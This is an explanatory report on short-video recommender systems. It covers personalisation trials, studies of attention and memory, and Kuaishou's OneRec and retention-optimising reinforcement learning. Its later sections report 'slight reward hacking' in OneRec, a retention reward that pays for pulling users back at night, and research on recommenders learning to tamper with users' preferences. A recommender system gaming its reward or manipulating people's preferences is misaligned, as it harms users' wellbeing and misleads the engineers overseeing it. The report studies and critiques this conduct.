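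*Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* outlines a larger trial with a control group, in which 700 users either kept their normal feed or turned personalisation off for two weeks. *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) appears to report its results, from 612 people in the EU. Turning personalisation off reduced problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control, but had no measurable effect on mental health or affective polarisation.

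The trial could easily have missed a small effect on mental health. If the two groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, nearly four times the effect of leaving Facebook. Adjusting for participants' answers from before the trial would make the comparison more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook.

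Economists have run similar trials on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), a registry entry, describes a 2022 trial in which one group logged out of their accounts to turn off personalisation and another gave up Douyin. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), a summary of a talk, reports results from what seems to be the same trial. After four weeks without personalisation, people used Douyin less than the control group, reported working or studying more efficiently, and had a more negative view of the app. Those who had given up Douyin went back to their usual level of use, and their mental health was worse. Neither group changed in cognitive ability or polarization.

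The decline among people who gave up Douyin contrasts with the small improvements from leaving Facebook and Instagram. Perhaps the Douyin users missed an easy way to relax. The summary gives no figures, so it is hard to know how much weight the result deserves. Logging out of an account also removes other features, such as the list of followed accounts, and it may not end personalisation, since the app might still adapt to what a guest watches.

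A second Douyin trial planned to recruit 750 people, in three groups of 250, for four weeks from December 2024. Its analysis plan, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes a program that checks eight times a day whether participants have logged in. Weekly surveys cover loneliness, happiness, stress, anxiety, concentration and sleep. The registry entry, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025), lists no results.

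In *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, Gong and Li studied patience, the willingness to wait for a larger reward. In laboratory and field experiments in China, turning off personalised short-video recommendations made men more patient but had no effect on women. Gong and Li attribute this difference to men's preference for more stimulating clips. If they are right, the content of the clips matters at least as much as whether an algorithm chose them.

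The most consistent result across these trials is that people watch less, or feel more in control, when the feed is less personalised. But the 88 users also enjoyed it less, which complicates the case for making such a feed the default. People may feel more in control partly because the feed shows them less that they want to watch.

### Choosing the clips and ordering them

Personalisation involves both selecting clips and ordering them. In *SILC*, Masood and colleagues changed only the order, to save money on video delivery. If several people nearby are due to see the same clip, a local server can fetch it once, provided the system can move the clip within each person's list. The researchers needed to know whether viewers would mind the reordering.

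In late 2023, 44 people on an American campus watched their own For You feeds on a laptop in two ten-minute sessions. In one session, a browser extension shuffled the clips within each list of about 30, without adding or removing any. Participants did not know which session was which. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their engagement at an average of 4.92 in both sessions.

The ratings were self-reported rather than based on watch time, and the study was small. If people's two ratings were moderately correlated, the true difference could still be about 0.4 points in either direction. The extension also left the order of the lists themselves unchanged, so the study can't show what would happen if TikTok shuffled a whole day's clips.

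Masood and colleagues ran a related test in *Counting How the Seconds Count* and reached a different conclusion. When the extension secretly removed a random 30% of clips, the average engagement of 34 online participants fell from 5.26 to 4.79. Removing 5% made no detectable difference to another 21. They take this as evidence that the sequence matters, perhaps because TikTok spaces out similar clips and the removals bring them together. But a complete shuffle should disrupt that spacing even more. Removing clips also changes the selection, and it may have made the page behave oddly. The 0.47-point fall is close to the largest effect that the shuffling study could have missed, so the two results may not conflict.

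Selection plausibly matters more than order on TikTok, because viewers meet every clip in turn and the first one lacks the advantage it would have on a page of suggestions. Participants in the removal study watched between 22 and 31 clips per session on average, roughly one full list, so shuffling a list would change when they saw most clips but not whether they saw them. Order would have more influence over someone who opens the app for a minute. It could also affect when a person stops watching, which can't be measured in sessions of fixed length.

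This suggests that rearranging clips the platform has already chosen may do little to improve a short-video feed. If all 30 clips are about dieting, for example, changing their order won't help. A viewer would need some influence over which clips are retrieved.

### Telling a feed what to show

Language models let people describe what they want. Asking a model whether each of billions of items fits a request would take far too long, so Carroll and colleagues designed CTRL-Rec to do most of the computation in advance. They had one language model write requests that film viewers might make, and another score how well various films fitted them. They used 220,000 of these examples to train a two-tower model like the one on Instagram's Explore page, but with requests in place of users.

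Such a model is fast enough for the request to influence retrieval as well as ranking. In the score, the request adds an extra term to the usual weighted sum:

score = usual score + (weight of the request × predicted fit with the request)

The researchers ranked the films separately by each part and then combined the ranks, because this worked better than adding the raw scores. The weight sets how far the request can override past behaviour.

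Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating website, tried recommendations based on their ratings. They spent eight minutes with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests, in varying order. On scales from 1 to 7, adding written requests raised their sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4, the ease of expressing a preference from 3.2 to 6.2, and satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. They marked 16% of films as interesting with written requests and 14% with filters alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

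These were film enthusiasts with time to think about what they wanted, and the study gave almost all the weight to their requests. Someone scrolling through short clips in bed may not want to write anything, and may forget by the tenth clip what they asked for. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts meant to solve this problem.

A Compass user enters a subject and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands this into a short description, and the extension compares the description with each upcoming clip. It removes clips that match an "Avoid" subject. When a match is uncertain, it shows the viewer a question during the clip and uses the answer to refine the description. It also suggests new preferences, for example after someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one.

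Compass has no access to YouTube's ranking, so it acts on a viewer's written request by faking the kind of viewing behaviour that the recommender already uses as a signal. If clips on a "See More" subject make up less than 6% of the feed over 48 hours, the extension searches for the subject in a background tab, then plays and likes some of the results. If the feed doesn't change in response, Compass inserts clips itself.

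Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven others for ten days. Each person had up to five half-hour sessions. The simpler version also accepted written preferences, but people had to leave the feed to change them or to realign it.

| | Simpler version | Compass |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feed on "See More" subjects | 20.3% | 49.3% |
| Share of viewing time on those subjects | 21.0% | 58.7% |
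| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 0.14 | 11.5 |
| Sense of control over the feed (1 to 7) | 4.19 | 5.28 |

Part of the first difference follows from the design, since Compass inserted 107 clips. But viewers could have swiped past them, and the share of viewing time suggests they didn't. The prompts also seem to have mattered. One person with the simpler version forgot it existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind", and people in that group realigned their feeds by hand less than twice each on average.

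The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and mostly sought people aged 18 to 24, the heaviest users of short video. They asked participants not to use their YouTube accounts outside the sessions, so the study did not test Compass alongside a full day's ordinary scrolling. Compass users also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but the groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance.

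## Rapid sequences of short videos and their effect on attention

Tools such as Compass can change which clips a person sees, but the clips still arrive in rapid succession, often several a minute. Many people worry that this pace damages attention. The worry combines three claims:

- Switching between clips makes people worse at a task they do soon afterwards.
- Heavy viewing weakens attention lastingly.
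- People whose attention is already weak watch more clips.

A laboratory experiment can test in under two hours whether watching a rapid sequence of short videos affects attention on the next task, and several have done so. Testing for lasting harm would take months, and most of the evidence on it comes instead from surveys, which find that heavy viewers tend to have poorer attention.

### Forgetting a plan after watching clips

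Prospective memory is remembering to carry out a planned action at the right moment, such as taking a pill with dinner. It is easily disrupted because the person has to keep the plan in mind while doing something else.

Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, tested how well 60 people aged 19 to 34 remembered to carry out an intention before and after a ten-minute break. Participants decided whether strings of letters on a screen were German words. They also had to remember to press a special key whenever the German word for blue, purple or green appeared, which happened 16 times among 160 ordinary trials. During the break, some scrolled through their own TikTok or Twitter feed, some watched a single YouTube video, and others rested without a screen.

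In the TikTok group, accuracy on the colour words fell from 80% to 49%. It did not fall significantly in any other group, and all the groups recognised ordinary words as well as before. TikTok viewers could therefore still do the main task but often failed to follow the extra instruction. Twitter also changes subject quickly, and YouTube also shows video, so Chiossi and colleagues suspect that the combination of video and fast switching caused the drop.

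The TikTok group had only 15 people, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 41 percentage points. The group also consisted of regular TikTok users, because the researchers randomly assigned each person either to rest or to the app that person used most. Testing everyone before the break accounts for differences in starting ability, but TikTok users might also respond differently to any interruption.

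In *Context-switching in short-form videos*, Barton and Smyth (2025) divided 45 people into three groups. One group could switch between short videos without limit, one had its switching restricted, and one watched no short videos. Prospective memory got worse in the group with unlimited switching and improved in the group with restricted switching. This suggests that switching, rather than short videos in general, caused the decline. But the groups were small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice at the task.

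*The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* (Zhai, Guo and Wang, 2026) reports the largest and most recent of these experiments, in which 106 Chinese students watched videos for 40 minutes. One group used their own personalised short-video feeds, and the other chose long videos and could change them at most once every ten minutes. Everyone then judged whether the colour of a word matched one of four coloured blocks they had just seen. Some students also had to press the spacebar when they saw either of two particular words, and others when they saw any word in red.

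The short-video group remembered to press the bar 47% of the time, compared with 62% for the long-video group, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Each student had only four chances, so the averages were 1.9 and 2.5 correct responses. The effect is about half the size of the drop that Chiossi and colleagues found, even though these students watched for four times as long. The tasks differed, which may explain some of the gap, but small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

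Zhai and colleagues excluded students who completely forgot the spacebar instruction or did very badly on the colour task, which removed nine people from the short-video groups and five from the long-video groups. Completely forgetting the instruction is a failure of prospective memory, so the exclusions may have hidden part of the effect. The study had no group that rested, so we can't tell whether short videos impaired memory or long ones helped it.

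The short-video group did worse by about the same amount, 14 and 15 percentage points, at watching for two particular words and at noticing a red word during a task about colour, even though watching for the two words takes more effort. This suggests that attention residue, a popular explanation in which part of a person's attention stays on the last thing they were doing, is not the only cause. If it were, short videos should mainly harm plans that take effort to monitor.

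In a second experiment, 64 students had only one word to watch for, and the gap was 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Zhai and colleagues conclude that simple plans can withstand the interference, and suggest linking an intention to a single reminder. But the evidence that a single cue protects people is weak, because an experiment of this size would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one found with two words.

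Short videos may also affect how people prepare to switch tasks. In *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 72 people to 30 minutes of TikTok-style clips, a documentary or no video. Participants then alternated between tasks, with a cue before each one showing which was next. Those who had watched the clips seemed to use the cue less to prepare, a result that Luo and colleagues call preliminary.

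These experiments are reasonable evidence that a session of short videos can briefly interfere with remembering plans. However, they tested people straight after viewing, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. If it fades within half an hour, it would matter to someone returning to work from a break, but it would not mean that the feed had damaged their attention.

### Switching videos to escape boredom

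People often swipe because the current clip bores them. *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024), a series of seven experiments with 1,223 people, found that boredom increased switching. When 140 American adults had ten minutes to watch a set of dull videos, they skipped to the next one 9.6 times on average, compared with 6.3 times for an interesting set.

Switching did not relieve the boredom, though. In most of the other experiments, each person spent one period with a single video or article and another in which they were free to switch. The order of the periods varied, and people rated their boredom from 1 to 7 after each period. A separate group of students only predicted how they would feel.

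| | People | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching | Effect of switching (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' predictions | 231 | 4.59 | 3.56 | −0.57 |
| One video, or seven to switch between | 159 | 3.26 | 3.72 | +0.25 |
| Skipping within a long video | 166 | 3.02 | 3.47 | +0.23 |
| Own choice of videos on YouTube | 174 | 2.49 | 2.74 | +0.16 |
| One online article, or seven | 178 | 2.57 | 2.58 | +0.01 |
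| One video, or fourteen | 175 | 2.38 | 2.40 | +0.01 |

Students expected to be less bored if they were free to switch, and 81% said they would choose that freedom. In the next two experiments, being free to switch made students more bored, and they found the videos less absorbing, satisfying and meaningful. Tam and Inzlicht think enjoyment depends on becoming immersed, which is difficult for someone who keeps checking whether something else is better.

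The YouTube result is less convincing. Satisfaction and absorption did not differ, and the rise in boredom was no longer significant in an analysis that included ratings from the start of the study and after a filler task. When participants had to stay with one video, they could take as long as they liked to choose it before the ten minutes began, and they took about two minutes on average. Any searching they did when they could switch used up viewing time. The single video may therefore have been better chosen, as well as watched without interruption.

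The last two experiments found no average effect. The experiment with articles recruited American adults with an average age of 40, so either the older participants or the change from video to text could explain the result. People who read the single article after being free to switch between seven rated it 3.07 for boredom, compared with 2.13 for those who read it first. A single article may feel duller after a choice of seven, although people also became more bored as the session went on.

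These experiments used documentaries, articles and ordinary YouTube videos, mostly several minutes long. TikTok's recommender chooses the next clip by predicting what the viewer will watch, which might make switching more rewarding. The results suggest that skipping is a poor way to relieve boredom in some settings, but they don't show that a short-video feed makes people bored.

### What the surveys find

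Evidence on lasting effects comes mainly from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They usually report a pooled correlation, which is an average across studies of how closely two things go together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relationship. Squaring it gives the share of variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14%.

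*Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, is the best-known review and covered 71 studies and 98,299 people. Heavier short-video use was associated with poorer cognition (a correlation of 0.34), including poorer attention (0.38) and weaker impulse control (0.41). The link with poorer mental health was weaker, at 0.21 overall, and was strongest for stress (0.34) and anxiety (0.33). Short-video use was not significantly linked to body image or self-esteem.

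The huge total sample overstates the evidence on attention. Brown (2025) points out in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain* that the results on cognition came from only 14 of the studies, all in China. Brown's article is an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, but its figures come from the meta-analysis itself.

Mental health has received more study. A meta-analysis by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health* (March 2026), covered 58 studies of 96,676 people. More use was associated with more depression (0.24), anxiety (0.26), loneliness (0.33), stress (0.41) and boredom (0.42). Use had no significant overall link with positive feelings or wellbeing.

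The systematic review *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, June 2026) covered 42 studies, all of people aged 25 or under. Heavy viewing, typically at least four hours a day, was associated with more inattention, impulsivity, anxiety and depression. But the studies used different thresholds for excessive viewing, from two hours a day to seven, and all relied on people's own reports of how much they watched rather than on phone or app records.

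| | Nguyen and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Ebster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 71 | 58 | 42 |
| Main design | 87% correlational | 90% cross-sectional | 88% cross-sectional |
| Main location | 74% in Asia | 95% in China | 76% in China |

A cross-sectional study measures everything at one point in time. Ebster and colleagues rated the evidence with GRADE, a standard system with four levels of certainty. Observational studies start at "low" and can move up or down. Twelve of the 42 stayed at "low" and 30 dropped to "very low", for reasons such as small samples or indirect measures. The three reviews agree, but they cover much the same period and probably many of the same studies, so they don't independently confirm one another.

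### Why a pooled correlation can't show direction

Surveys that link heavy viewing with poor attention can't separate cause from effect, and neither can those that link social media with low mood. Clips may have weakened people's attention, or people who find it hard to concentrate may prefer entertainment that takes little effort. In *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health*, Dolan (2025) notes that the researchers raised the second possibility.

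A third factor, such as lack of sleep, could also cause both heavy viewing and poor attention. Suppose that lack of sleep correlates at 0.6 with each, and that viewing and attention have no effect on each other. Heavy viewing and poor attention would still correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, almost as strongly as in the meta-analysis. Only about half of the studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed adjusted for any such factor, most often age or gender. About 10% adjusted for other social media use, so many of the correlations may reflect time on phones in general.

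Pooling more cross-sectional studies can show more precisely how closely viewing and attention go together, but not which came first. Tang and colleagues included a few studies that followed people over time or tried to change their behaviour, but used only the correlations from the start of each. They also left out experiments in which people were told what to watch. These choices made the results easier to combine but removed the evidence that could have shown the direction of any effect.

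Brain measurements have the same limitation when researchers take them only once. In an Austrian study that Ebster and colleagues describe, 14 students who watched short videos for over four hours a day had a weaker brain response to rare images than 15 who watched for under three. A weaker response often indicates less attention to the image, but the heavier viewers may already have had it before they started using TikTok.

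Nguyen and colleagues suggest a plausible way that viewing could cause lasting harm. People may get used to fast, stimulating clips, so that reading or solving a hard problem feels less rewarding, while each new clip strengthens the habit of looking for another. But they also cite work by Lin and colleagues that shows how survey and experimental results can differ. Heavier viewers had worse sustained attention in a cross-sectional comparison, but a longer experiment found no significant change in attention after people watched short videos.

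### When a measure of viewing also measures distress

The strength of the link depends heavily on how researchers measure viewing. Some ask how long people watch, while others use scales of "problematic use" or addiction. Brown reports the pooled correlations from *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* for each kind of measure. The table shows them with the signs reversed, so higher numbers mean a stronger link with poor outcomes.

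| Measure of viewing | Poorer cognition | Poorer mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Emotional attachment to the app | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Addiction scale | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The link between time spent and mental health was not statistically significant. Tang and colleagues similarly found a correlation of −0.02 between routine use and anxiety, which is indistinguishable from zero. But 52 of their 58 studies measured addiction, so the pooled results mostly describe people who struggle to control their viewing rather than people who watch a lot.

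Part of the difference comes from the survey questions. Tang and colleagues define problematic use as including psychological dependence, emotional distress and trouble in daily life. Researchers might ask whether someone feels restless when they can't watch, or watches to escape a low mood. An anxious or depressed person is more likely to say yes, even if they watch no more than anyone else. If researchers then compare the answers with an anxiety questionnaire, some of the correlation arises because both measure distress.

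In an invented example, half of a scale measures viewing time, which correlates with depression at 0.10, and the other half measures distress about viewing, which correlates with depression at 0.50. If the two halves correlate with each other at 0.30 and count equally, the whole scale correlates with depression at 0.37. A reader who took the scale as a measure of viewing time would think the link was almost four times as strong as it is.

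The same problem can affect research on attention. A person who finds it hard to resist impulses will probably report difficulty putting the phone down, so a scale with questions about loss of control already partly measures self-control.

Brown argues that if short videos damaged the mind, people who watch more should have clearly worse results. The weak correlations with viewing time are evidence against large harms to the typical viewer, but people are bad at estimating how long they watch, and random errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in reported time were error, a true correlation of 0.28 between viewing time and poor cognition would appear as 0.20. Total time may also be the wrong measure if harm depends on when people watch or how often they switch.

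A link with problematic use is still meaningful, because someone who wants to stop watching and can't has a problem even if the clips did not cause their anxiety. But the scales used to measure problematic use can't show whether changing the feed would help that person.

### Separating the algorithm from the pace

Ebster and colleagues distinguish personalised selection, infinite scroll and rapid switching between videos as three features of short-video apps, but most of the studies they reviewed measured use of the apps as a whole. The memory experiments don't fully separate these features either. Chiossi and colleagues compared a personalised feed of short clips with one long video from a prepared list, and Zhai and colleagues compared personalised clips with long videos that people chose themselves. In both experiments, the source, length and pace of the videos changed together. Barton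 and Smyth come closest to isolating switching, but they did not test the effect of who or what selected the clips. The trials that turned off TikTok's personalisation changed how clips were selected, but people still saw a rapid series of short clips.

None of these studies, then, isolates the effect of algorithmic choice from those of clip length and fast switching. An experiment could do so by having people watch for 20 minutes and letting chance decide three things separately:

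- **Selection:** the videos come either from the person's own recommendations or from those of a stranger of similar age.
- **Length:** each video lasts either 30 seconds or ten minutes.
- **Switching:** the subject changes either every 30 seconds or every ten minutes.

This gives eight groups. Two of the four combinations of length and switching are harder to create. For short clips with little switching, the researchers could show a run of 30-second clips that continue the same story. For long videos with fast switching, they could alternate between two ten-minute videos every 30 seconds. A ninth group would rest. Participants would not be able to swipe, so the pace would be the same for everyone in a group. All participants would take the same prospective-memory test before and after.

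If memory got worse whenever the subject changed quickly, and people's own recommendations affected it no more than a stranger's, the cause would be the pace rather than the personalised selection. If it got worse only when personal recommendations arrived in quick succession, the effect would depend on the combination of pace and personalisation. Researchers would also need to ask people how absorbing they found the videos, because a stranger's recommendations might distract them less simply by being dull.

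A study with about 800 people across the eight viewing groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations from any one feature. Detecting whether one feature changes another's effect by that amount would take about four times as many people.

Testing for lasting harm would require a different trial, in which people watched either short clips or long videos for the same amount of time each day for several months. Researchers would test their attention before the trial and again afterward, following at least a day without either kind of video so that any temporary effect could fade. Another group could watch as usual while an app recorded their viewing. If people in this group who started with weaker attention later increased their viewing of short videos more than the others did, that would support the idea that poor attention leads people to short videos.

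## Kuaishou: generating a whole session of videos at once

Short-video apps fetch clips in batches. A recommender can evaluate each clip separately or choose the batch as a whole, and the Chinese company Kuaishou has tried both. Its main feed has over 400 million daily users, who spend an average of more than two hours a day in the app, according to *SWIM* (2026), a paper on how the feed is ordered. Kuaishou's engineers have published detailed accounts of what they reward their models for, so outsiders can check whether those rewards include anything about wellbeing.

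### Why the five best videos may not make the best list

Most rankers score each video separately, which works if a video's value doesn't depend on what comes before it. But viewers usually enjoy a fifth cooking clip in a row less than the first.

In this invented example, a system has five places to fill. The second column shows how long a viewer would watch each video if it appeared alone. Each cooking video loses six seconds of viewing for every cooking video before it.

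| Video | Seconds watched alone | Seconds in the list of top scorers | Seconds in the best list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cooking 2 | 29 | 23 | 23 |
| Cooking 3 | 28 | 16 | – |
| Cooking 4 | 27 | 9 | – |
| Cooking 5 | 26 | 2 | – |
| Football | 22 | – | 22 |
| Comedy | 20 | – | 20 |
| Travel | 18 | – | 18 |
| Total | | 80 | 113 |

The five highest-scoring videos are all about cooking, and together they keep the viewer watching for 80 seconds. The best list includes only two of them and keeps the viewer watching for 113 seconds.

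A reranking rule that allowed two videos per subject would produce the same list. But engineers have to write such rules by hand, and a simple limit doesn't account for videos that work better after another video, such as the second half of a story. A model that generates the whole list could learn both patterns from data.

### How OneRec generates a session

*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model that does the work of Kuaishou's separate retrieval and ranking stages. The model generates a "session", meaning the batch of 5 to 10 videos returned for one request. A single visit to the app can include many sessions.

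Like YouTube's PLUM, the model represents each video by a semantic ID. An ID has three tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, which allows about 550 billion combinations. The engineers sort the videos into groups of equal size so that a few tokens don't cover most of the collection.

The first half of the network, the encoder, processes the IDs of 256 videos that the person has watched properly or responded to, for example with a like or a share. It relates each video to all the others, so a football clip can count differently depending on whether the person mostly watches sport or comedy.

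The second half, the decoder, generates the new list one token at a time. A session of five videos takes 15 tokens, and the probability of each depends on the person's history and on every token before it:

P(list) = P(token 1 | history) × P(token 2 | history, token 1) × … × P(token 15 | history, tokens 1 to 14)

After two cooking videos, the model can therefore give a third one a lower probability. The system keeps the 128 most probable partial lists, extends them all, and again keeps the best 128, because always taking the most likely next token could lead to a poor list overall.

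The model first learns by imitating past sessions that Kuaishou considers good. The criteria include watching at least five of the videos, spending more than a set time on the session, and liking, saving or sharing something. A session in which someone enjoyed three videos and then stopped would not meet the first criterion.

The model can't learn by imitation which of two lists a person would prefer, because people see only one list per request. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict how someone would respond to a whole session. It relates the videos to one another before predicting watch time, views, follows and likes, so the same video can contribute more to the predictions in one list than in another.

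For 1% of training examples, OneRec generates 128 lists and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring list becomes the "winner" and the lowest-scoring one the "loser". A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts OneRec to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the winner) − log(new ÷ old probability of the loser)])

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the change in probabilities affects the loss. If β is 1, the loss starts at 0.69. Doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's reduces it to 0.22.

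In a live test on 1% of the main feed's traffic, OneRec raised total watch time by 1.68% and average viewing time per video by 6.56% compared with the existing system. Without preference optimisation, the gains were 1.21% and 5.01%. If both measures cover the same videos, people watched about 4.6% fewer videos but spent longer on each, on average. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the model did less well on interactions such as likes.

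The test compared two complete systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing the videos together. In an offline comparison, Kuaishou's own reward model predicted more watch time for OneRec's sessions than for those of an equally large model that chose each video separately. The comparison didn't measure how long viewers actually watched.

### The larger deployment

Kuaishou soon extended a different version of OneRec to about a quarter of requests. This version, described in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), generates each video without regard to the others on the list. It produces 512 candidates per request, and a reward model can then select from them. The reward model learns how to combine predicted clicks, likes, long views and other responses for each person, instead of using a fixed weighted sum.

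The engineers tested the system for a week on 5% of traffic, in both the main app and a lighter version called Kuaishou Lite.

| Change from the old system | Main app, OneRec alone | Main app, with reward-model selection | Lite, with reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +3.28% |
| Videos viewed | +1.98% | +2.52% | +3.39% |
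| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | +1.49% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | +3.20% |

The new system cost 10.6% as much to run as the old one, which had spent over half of its serving resources on communication and storage. It is less clear that the generative model caused the gain in viewing. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that OneRec alone only matched the old system's time in the app, and that the improvement came from adding the selection step. In the version that performed best, the model was again supplying candidates, and the selection step chose among them.

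The choice of reward also changed what people watched. In one set of tests, the model drew on only 32 candidates and the engineers rewarded it only for predicted viewing. Compared with the old system, this increased the gain in watch time from 1.62% to 3.17%, but also the drop in videos viewed from 4.18% to 9.87%. The report mentions "slight reward hacking", in which a model gets better at earning its reward without a matching improvement for users, and calls the design of the reward system "very rudimentary".

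A second version followed in August 2025. The first had used almost 98% of its computation to process people's histories. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a design without an encoder that reduced total computation by 94%. The new version also introduced a reward based on people's actual viewing. The system compares how long a person played each video with how long they played others of similar length. Videos that rank in the top quarter of a training batch get +1, those the person disliked get −1, and the rest get 0. If someone usually leaves one-minute videos after 15 seconds, one they watched for 40 seconds would rank high.

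This version increased time in the app by a further 0.467% on the main app and 0.741% on Lite. In a separate test on the main app, the earlier reward model raised comments by 15.5% and time in the app by 0.269%, while the new reward raised comments by 0.9% and time in the app by 0.299%.

In most of these tests, the new model handled only some of each person's requests. When it handled every request for 1% of users, views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Lite. A measure of how tightly the recommendations cluster rose by 11.7% and 7.9%, which suggests a narrower feed. The engineers call both trends concerning.

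### Later versions

By 2026, Kuaishou was using generative models at several stages. On Kwai, its Brazilian app, OneRec supplies the candidates for 57% of what people see, and separate stages then rank and rerank them. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that adding separate decoders for watch time, sharing and new videos raised usage time by 0.37% and the number of users still active a week later by 0.19%. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with a slower reasoning stage. Kuaishou tested this version on part of its local-services business and judged it mainly by revenue.

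The main feed's reranking stage still chooses a whole list, with a generator building about 70 lists from 60 candidates and an evaluator picking one. If each list had five videos, there would be about 655 million possible lists, so the generator has to find a few promising ones. *SWIM* describes a new evaluator that, in a week-long test, raised time in the app by 0.351% and a seven-day retention measure by 0.048%. *DIRECTOR* (2026) adds two more generators, whose lists go to the same evaluator as the existing lists.

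### Rewarding what happens later

A list can affect whether someone returns tomorrow as well as what they watch now. Reinforcement learning can take such effects into account. In this approach, the state is what the system knows about the person and the situation, and the action is what it recommends. The reward is a number that measures the result, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

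return = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose one feed would keep someone watching for 10 minutes today and 2 minutes on each of the next two days, while another would keep them watching for 6 minutes today and 8 on each of the next two. If γ is 0, only today counts, so the first feed scores higher. If γ is 0.9, the first scores 13.4 and the second 19.7.

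*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach at YouTube, where the possible actions were millions of videos. REINFORCE makes actions more likely when good rewards follow them. The training data was a problem because it came from earlier recommenders, which had shown some videos far more often than others.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses one of the YouTube team's simulations to explain the problem. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old recommender shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A new recommender that learns directly from the old one's data settles on items in the middle, because the best item hardly appears in that data. Weighting each example by the new recommender's probability of choosing the item, divided by the old one's, makes up for the best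 item's rarity, and the new recommender learns to choose it.

A second correction accounts for YouTube showing several videos at once. In another simulation, one item had a reward of 10, the next 9 and the rest 1. The first correction put almost all the probability on the best item, while the second split it about 60 to 40 between the top two.

Correcting for a whole sequence of choices is harder. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) divides the new policy's probability of making each choice by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios across successive steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, that sequence gets a weight of 1,024, so a few unusual sequences can dominate the training.

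### Kuaishou's reward for returning sooner

Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning to bring people back to the app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that adjusts the ranking formula each time someone requests more videos. Its inputs include the person's profile, recent behaviour and the available videos. It outputs eight weights, one for each predicted response, such as a long view, a like or a comment. The feed then shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums.

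The main objective is to shorten the time between leaving the app and opening it again. The discount factor is 0.95 from one visit to the next, so the gap after the tenth visit still counts 63% as much as the gap after the first. Return times are hard to learn from because they are known only hours or days later and depend on holidays, news and much else. Cai and colleagues therefore compare each return time with a prediction, and train separate policies for very active and less active users. They also reward watch time and interactions, which give faster feedback.

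In a live comparison with an automated search for good weights, the system's advantage grew for about 100 days. By then, people opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Kuaishou adopted the system for the whole app.

Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of satisfaction. But the system gets a higher reward if someone who closes the app at 1 a.m. reopens it at 3 a.m. than if they sleep until 7 a.m.

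### When changing the viewer pays

A system trained on later rewards may learn to change what people want, because doing so can increase its reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this concern in 2019. If γ is above 0, a recommendation that does badly today can still increase the total reward by making the person easier to engage tomorrow. A recommender that predicts only the next click can also change people's tastes through the feedback loop, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so.

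*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines this concern precisely. In its model, a recommendation can affect a person's preferences, which affect later clicks, which produce rewards. A system can learn "user tampering" if influencing preferences would increase its reward. It exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change preferences.

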